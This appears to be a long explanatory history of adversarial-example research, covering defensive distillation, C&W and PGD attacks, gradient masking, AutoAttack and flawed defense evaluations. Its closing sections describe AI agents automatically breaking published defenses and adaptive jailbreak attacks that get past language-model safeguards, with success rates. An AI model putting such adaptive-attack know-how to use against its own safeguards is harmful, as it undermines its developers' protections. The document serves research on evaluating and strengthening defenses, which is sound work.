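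Carlini and Wagner first tested whether adversarial examples made on one ordinary network would fool another, training each network on half of the MNIST training images. The share that fooled the second network rose steadily with κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation instead, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

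Distillation therefore made transfer harder but didn't prevent it, so an attacker can fool the distilled network without its parameters or gradients. A higher κ generally requires a larger change to the image, so this result doesn't show that tiny changes transfer.

### Whether a simpler attack would have been enough

The fast gradient sign method at first failed against distillation because the gradients were zero. Dividing the logits by $T$ had made L-BFGS work, but the fast gradient sign method still failed. In the August version, Carlini and Wagner compared the method's direction with random directions. On ordinary networks, it was often 10 standard deviations better than the expected result for a random direction, but on a distilled network it was only 1 standard deviation better. In the 2017 version, they dropped this comparison and wrote of the failure, "We are unable to explain this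 phenomenon."

Carlini and Wagner cite *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* for the failure. In it, Papernot and McDaniel reported that the method's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% on an ordinary network to under 1.5% at $T$ = 100. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) later distilled networks at $T$ = 50 on MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of printed letters. They found that the "adversarial" images were usually identical to the originals because the gradient was zero. Images made to fool other networks also fooled the distilled ones.

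Ross and Doshi-Velez then tried a targeted form of the same one-step attack, which changes each pixel to make a chosen wrong label more likely. The gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others.

Katzir and Elovici worked out why. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial Z_i} = F_i - y_i$$

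where $y_i$ is 1 for the label used in the loss and 0 for every other class. An untargeted attack uses the correct label, to which a distilled network gives a probability of almost exactly 1, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack uses the target label, whose probability is almost 0, so the gradient at that logit is 0 − 1 = −1. They confirmed the difference on a network distilled at $T$ = 30 to tell two digits apart. One-step and iterative gradient sign attacks both got past the defense in their targeted forms, and both attacks are older than Carlini and Wagner's.

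They conclude from this that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable only against targeted ones, which gives the defense too much credit. With two classes, moving away from one label means moving toward the other, so the exact gradients of the targeted and untargeted losses give the same direction. The gradient sign method uses only that direction, so both attacks would produce the same altered image in exact arithmetic. The protection against the untargeted attack comes entirely from rounding.

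The 2019 analysis doesn't fully solve Carlini and Wagner's puzzle either. They describe the fast gradient sign method with a target label, so by this formula its gradient should not have vanished. Their software may have rounded the probability to zero before taking its logarithm, which would make the formula invalid. They also counted only images that received the chosen label, whereas Ross and Doshi-Velez counted any wrong label as an error. Neither point explains why dividing the logits by $T$ didn't help. Still, the later experiments show that a simple attack could fool a distilled network, although the C&W attacks were needed to measure how small the change could be.

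### Two recommendations to designers of defenses

Carlini and Wagner end the 2017 paper by asking anyone who proposes a defense to do two things:

1. Run a powerful attack directly on the defended network, and establish robustness under the L2 distance in particular.
2. Make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network, and show that they don't fool the defended one.

The second test checks the first. If a defense hides its gradients completely, a direct attack will fail even if adversarial examples exist nearby, but examples made for another network may still work.

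Carlini and Wagner's emphasis on L2 is harder to justify. They argue that a defense that stops their L2 attack will also stop their L0 and L-infinity attacks. This is reasonable for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack at every step, but the L-infinity attack is a separate search. The emphasis on L2 also fits poorly with their statement that a secure defense must resist attacks under all three distances.

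In their July 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner urged designers to find out why an attack fails on their defense and to consider whether someone who knew about the defense could adapt the attack to it. Following this advice would have exposed distillation's weakness without a new attack, since the repair to the existing JSMA attack began with dividing the logits by $T$.

### The reply from distillation's authors

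Papernot and McDaniel's July 2016 paper doesn't cite the note, which had appeared only days before. That November, they and other researchers acknowledged it in a survey, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), writing that Carlini and Wagner had found an attack variant that distillation "fails to mitigate on one dataset".

The survey gives more attention to an attack from the same group. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute network using only the labels that a distilled MNIST network returned, then used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial examples on the substitute. These examples fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100), while the same method failed when applied directly to the distilled network. They called the problem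 gradient masking, meaning that a defense removes the gradients that attacks rely on but leaves the network's mistakes in place. The survey concludes that an attacker can get around any such defense by transferring adversarial examples from a substitute.

The repaired JSMA took less computation per step than the original, and the targeted gradient sign method needs only a single step. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post that Papernot co-wrote, therefore describes what happened poorly when it says that an attacker can easily break the defense with more computing power. The post also says that distillation masks gradients "accidentally".

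In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that defensive distillation "can now be evaded", citing both the substitute attack and Carlini and Wagner's paper, and they set out to fix its "numerical instabilities". Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network labels each training image 20 times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and the variation in its logits is used to measure uncertainty. The second network learns an extra "outlier" class, which receives more of the probability when the first network was less certain. The aim is for adversarial examples to end up in that class.

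Papernot and McDaniel's tests of the new version came close to what Carlini and Wagner had recommended. They ran an optimization attack based on the 2017 paper directly on the new network, and also tried adversarial examples made on other networks, both defended and undefended. On MNIST, the network recovered the correct label or flagged the image as an outlier for a large fraction of fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 change below 4. The optimization attack still succeeded for values of κ between 2 and 2.5. Accuracy on ordinary images was 97.28% with the defense and 98.41% without it. Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary, and they didn't report an attack redesigned to avoid the outlier class, so it is unclear how well the new version would resist one.

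## From one benchmark attack to standards for testing defenses, 2017 to 2026

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that by early 2018 it was standard practice to test new defenses with optimization attacks, as Papernot and McDaniel did. New defenses that seemed to pass these tests kept appearing. Over the following years, researchers replaced the C&W attacks with simpler ones and worked out what a defense has to do beyond surviving a standard attack.

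### PGD replaces the C&W attacks

In June 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues introduced projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The C&W attacks look for the smallest change that fools a network. PGD fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the most harmful change within that limit. For the L-infinity distance, each step is

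$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, α is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε at 0.1 and α at 0.04, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and brightens at every step goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.60 instead of 0.62. This is the iterative sign method of Kurakin and colleagues with a random starting point.

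Because ε is fixed, the attack needs no constant $c$ and no binary search, and a few dozen steps often suffice. At that speed, Madry and colleagues could run the attack throughout training and teach the network to classify the altered images correctly. This defense is called adversarial training. It looks for network weights θ that minimize the loss under the worst change within the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

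PGD approximates the inner maximum. A full C&W attack on every training image would have been far too slow.

Carlini thinks PGD deserved to win "on technical grounds alone". He regrets the complexity of his own attack, which made it slow and, worse in his view, hard to understand. PGD also had a name, while at Berkeley he and Wagner just called theirs "the optimization attack". He still defends the decision to build on gradient descent. Other researchers were then designing clever heuristics, which can fool an undefended network but are very hard to adapt to a defended one.

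The C&W attacks stayed in use for the L2 distance. Athalye and colleagues used PGD for L-infinity and the C&W attack for L2. They wrote that the choice of optimizer matters far less than whether the attack is iterative.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A badly chosen step size can still make a weak network look robust to PGD. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove that risk with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their own step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and uses no gradients, so a defense can't stop it by hiding gradients. AutoAttack counts the network as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

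One of the PGD versions uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. Write $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, much as in Carlini and Wagner's $f_6$. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/8, or −0.375. If a defense makes every logit 100 times larger, as distillation roughly did, the loss is −300/800, which is still −0.375. The plain gap would grow from 3 to 300, and the gradient of cross-entropy would round to zero.

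Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and other researchers started the same year, uses AutoAttack to rank defenses at a fixed ε. It excludes defenses for which this test isn't meaningful, such as those that process images randomly.

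### Where the C&W attacks rank now

Researchers who propose new attacks usually compare them with older ones on different networks and with different amounts of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations under the same budget of 2,000 queries per image, counting each run of the network and each gradient computation as one query. They scored each attack against the best result any attack found for each image, so a score of 100 means that no other attack found a smaller change for any image.

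The table gives average scores on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them defended. The C&W range for L2 is an average of the published scores for each network.

| Distance | Best attack | Its score | C&W implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | not tested |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9 | 65 to 82 |
| L-infinity | APGD, targeted (from AutoAttack) | 97.6 | about 63 |

The C&W attack ranks in the middle of the table for L2 and among the five worst for L-infinity. On the undefended network, its best L2 implementation scored 96, close to the leaders' 98.9. On a network whose defense obscures its gradients, it scored 79, while the best attack scored 95.8. The L-infinity results are erratic, with one library's version scoring 94.9 on one adversarially trained network and 0.6 on another.

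The query budget limits the C&W attacks more than most. Each step takes two queries, so 2,000 queries allow about 1,000 steps, while the original L2 attack could take 200,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues therefore had to shorten it. Their ranking shows how much each attack achieves with modest computation, and it may understate what the full C&W attack would find. Most of the leading attacks normalize the gradient and shrink their steps over time, and only a few use Adam.

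### Ten detectors, 2017

A better attack does not settle whether a defense works, because its designers can pass a strong attack that was never aimed at their defense. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed this with ten detectors, methods that try to recognize adversarial examples and reject them. They put the detectors through up to three tests:

1. Run the ordinary C&W L2 attack, as if the attacker didn't know about the detector.
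2. Design an attack against the detector, knowing all its parameters.
3. Attack a substitute, knowing how the designers trained the detector but not its parameters, and rely on transferability.

One detector, by Grosse and colleagues, adds an extra class to the network and trains the network to assign adversarial examples to it. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of unseen C&W examples that Carlini and Wagner had made on the original network. When they ran the same attack on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, because an image that gets the target label is not assigned to the extra class. The mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

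Gong and colleagues used a separate network as the detector, so the attack had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one. They kept the classifier's logits $Z_F$ and added a logit for an "adversarial" class:

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

$Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the classifier's highest logit is 10, a detector score of 0.2 makes the new logit 12, so the combined network labels the image "adversarial". A score of −0.2 makes the new logit 8, so the image keeps the classifier's label. The ordinary C&W attack, run on the combined network, again succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it stays nearly linear, and they warn that a more obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

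In the first test, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. Attacks designed for the detectors defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner concluded that designers should run this kind of evaluation as a first step and not rely on MNIST alone.

### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

Athalye and colleagues next examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. The attackers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the limits that each paper had set.

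Gradients can go wrong in three ways, and each needs its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.67 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forward but used a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique they call BPDA.
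- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defense alters the image or the network at random. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defenses that run a long computation on the image first. An attacker can approximate that computation or search over a different set of variables.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The paper proposing a random resizing defense had described an attack over many random draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

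The two defenses they could not weaken both use adversarial training. The one by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. Its designers had already checked for the warning signs of masked gradients, which Athalye and colleagues list:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network does better than a white-box attack.
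- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Distillation had shown the second sign in 2016, when examples made on a substitute network worked and direct attacks did not.

Athalye and colleagues also ask designers to specify what the attacker knows, to state a claim others can test, such as an accuracy at a given ε, and to try an adaptive attack, by which they mean one designed after the defense is final, with knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defense, the attack has to change too.

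### Guidelines and thirteen more defenses, 2019 and 2020

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turns the earlier lessons into a checklist, without testing any defenses itself. Carlini wrote it with eight others, including Papernot, Goodfellow, Kurakin and Madry. Under the checklist, designers should state their assumptions about the attacker, run adaptive attacks, release their code and trained networks, check that the attack has run long enough to converge, and plot accuracy against the size of the change. The plot is a useful check because accuracy must fall to the level of guessing once the allowed change is large enough.

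By 2020 most designers of defenses were trying to follow the advice on adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry examined thirteen such defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. They had picked the defenses for their teaching value, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the field. Their main point was that no single strategy would have worked against every defense. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must be carefully fitted to each defense. On this view AutoAttack is a minimum test, as the C&W attacks had been, because it isn't designed around the particular defense being tested.

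### One changed line, 2024

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Carlini and Wagner's paper appeared in 2017, accepted a defense called Sabre for its 2024 meeting. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of its designers' evaluation code.

The line applied BPDA, the 2018 technique for approximating gradients, to a part of the defense where it weakened the attack. Without that line, the designers' attack worked. The designers then added a component that the paper had not described. This component rounded numbers, so the attack should have used BPDA, but the evaluation left it out. Adding BPDA broke the defense again. A third version arrived in late May with changes to about 300 lines of code, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

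Readers could have spotted the problem from the reported results, without running the code. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change each pixel by 0.5. Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so that attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray. The network must then give them all the same label, which is right about 10% of the time. Carlini and others had warned about this in two earlier papers. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), so leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the one it used.

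A defense at the previous year's symposium had a similar flaw. Its designers reported that an attacker succeeded only about 30% of the time when allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5, although a change of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other. Carlini guesses that reviewers don't realize how hard the problem is.

### The objection to small changes

All these evaluations limit how far an image may change, but real attackers often face no such limit. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or take a new one. Carlini accepts the point and regrets that the 2017 paper ignored it. He argues, however, that succeeding with small changes is harder, so an attacker who can do that can also succeed with large ones.

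Small-distance tests are good at showing that a defense fails but poor at showing that a system is safe to deploy. If a network mislabels an image after a tiny change, giving the attacker more freedom can't help the defender, provided the attacker has the same access to the network. But a network that withstands every change up to 0.031 per pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture or pastes an object into it. It may also fail when changes are measured by a different distance. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training for L-infinity gives only limited protection under other measures. Carlini wrote in 2022 that researchers still had not found much better distance functions.

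### AI agents as attackers, 2025

Tramèr and colleagues had said that people must tailor adaptive attacks to each defense by hand. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do it. They started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these down to defenses with public code, and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 from a self-study course, where real defenses are rewritten in code that is easy to analyze. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a set limit. It succeeds if the network's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

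In March 2025 the best agent on the original code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 implementations, or 21%. The agent worked in four stages, which show where it got stuck:

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a usable form | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Most of the failures came before the attack itself. The models broke none of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 course versions (75%) but only 13% of the original implementations. Giving an agent the published attack on a defense didn't help much, so memorized solutions probably explain little of the agent's success.

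The scores rose within months. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 30% on original code for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for their strongest combination of agents, which also broke 87% of the course versions. By mid-2025, then, agents had automated more than a third of a task that experts in 2020 thought nobody could automate. Much stronger models have appeared since.

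### From images to language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker can write any prompt, so there is no natural counterpart to ε. The old mistakes in testing have still come back. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that designers often test defenses on fixed collections of known attacks, or with weak attacks that take no account of the defense. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

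Ehghaghi and colleagues also want evaluators to report how much effort an attack takes. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% failure rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure the computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. In one model family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters increased that computation 20-fold for a gradient-based attack, but less than 3-fold for one based on ready-made templates.

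This departs from the 2018 advice of Athalye and colleagues, who argued that a defense adds no robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether adversarial examples exist, but a company running a public service may gain something from slowing attackers down. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experts and automated attacks can still consistently get past the safeguards of the most advanced models, but developers have greatly increased the effort it takes.

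Testing with a single attack can be misleading here as well. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had received extra safety training. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal succeeded less often against the version with extra training (75%, down from 98%), but the gradient-based attack succeeded more often (67%, up from 36%).
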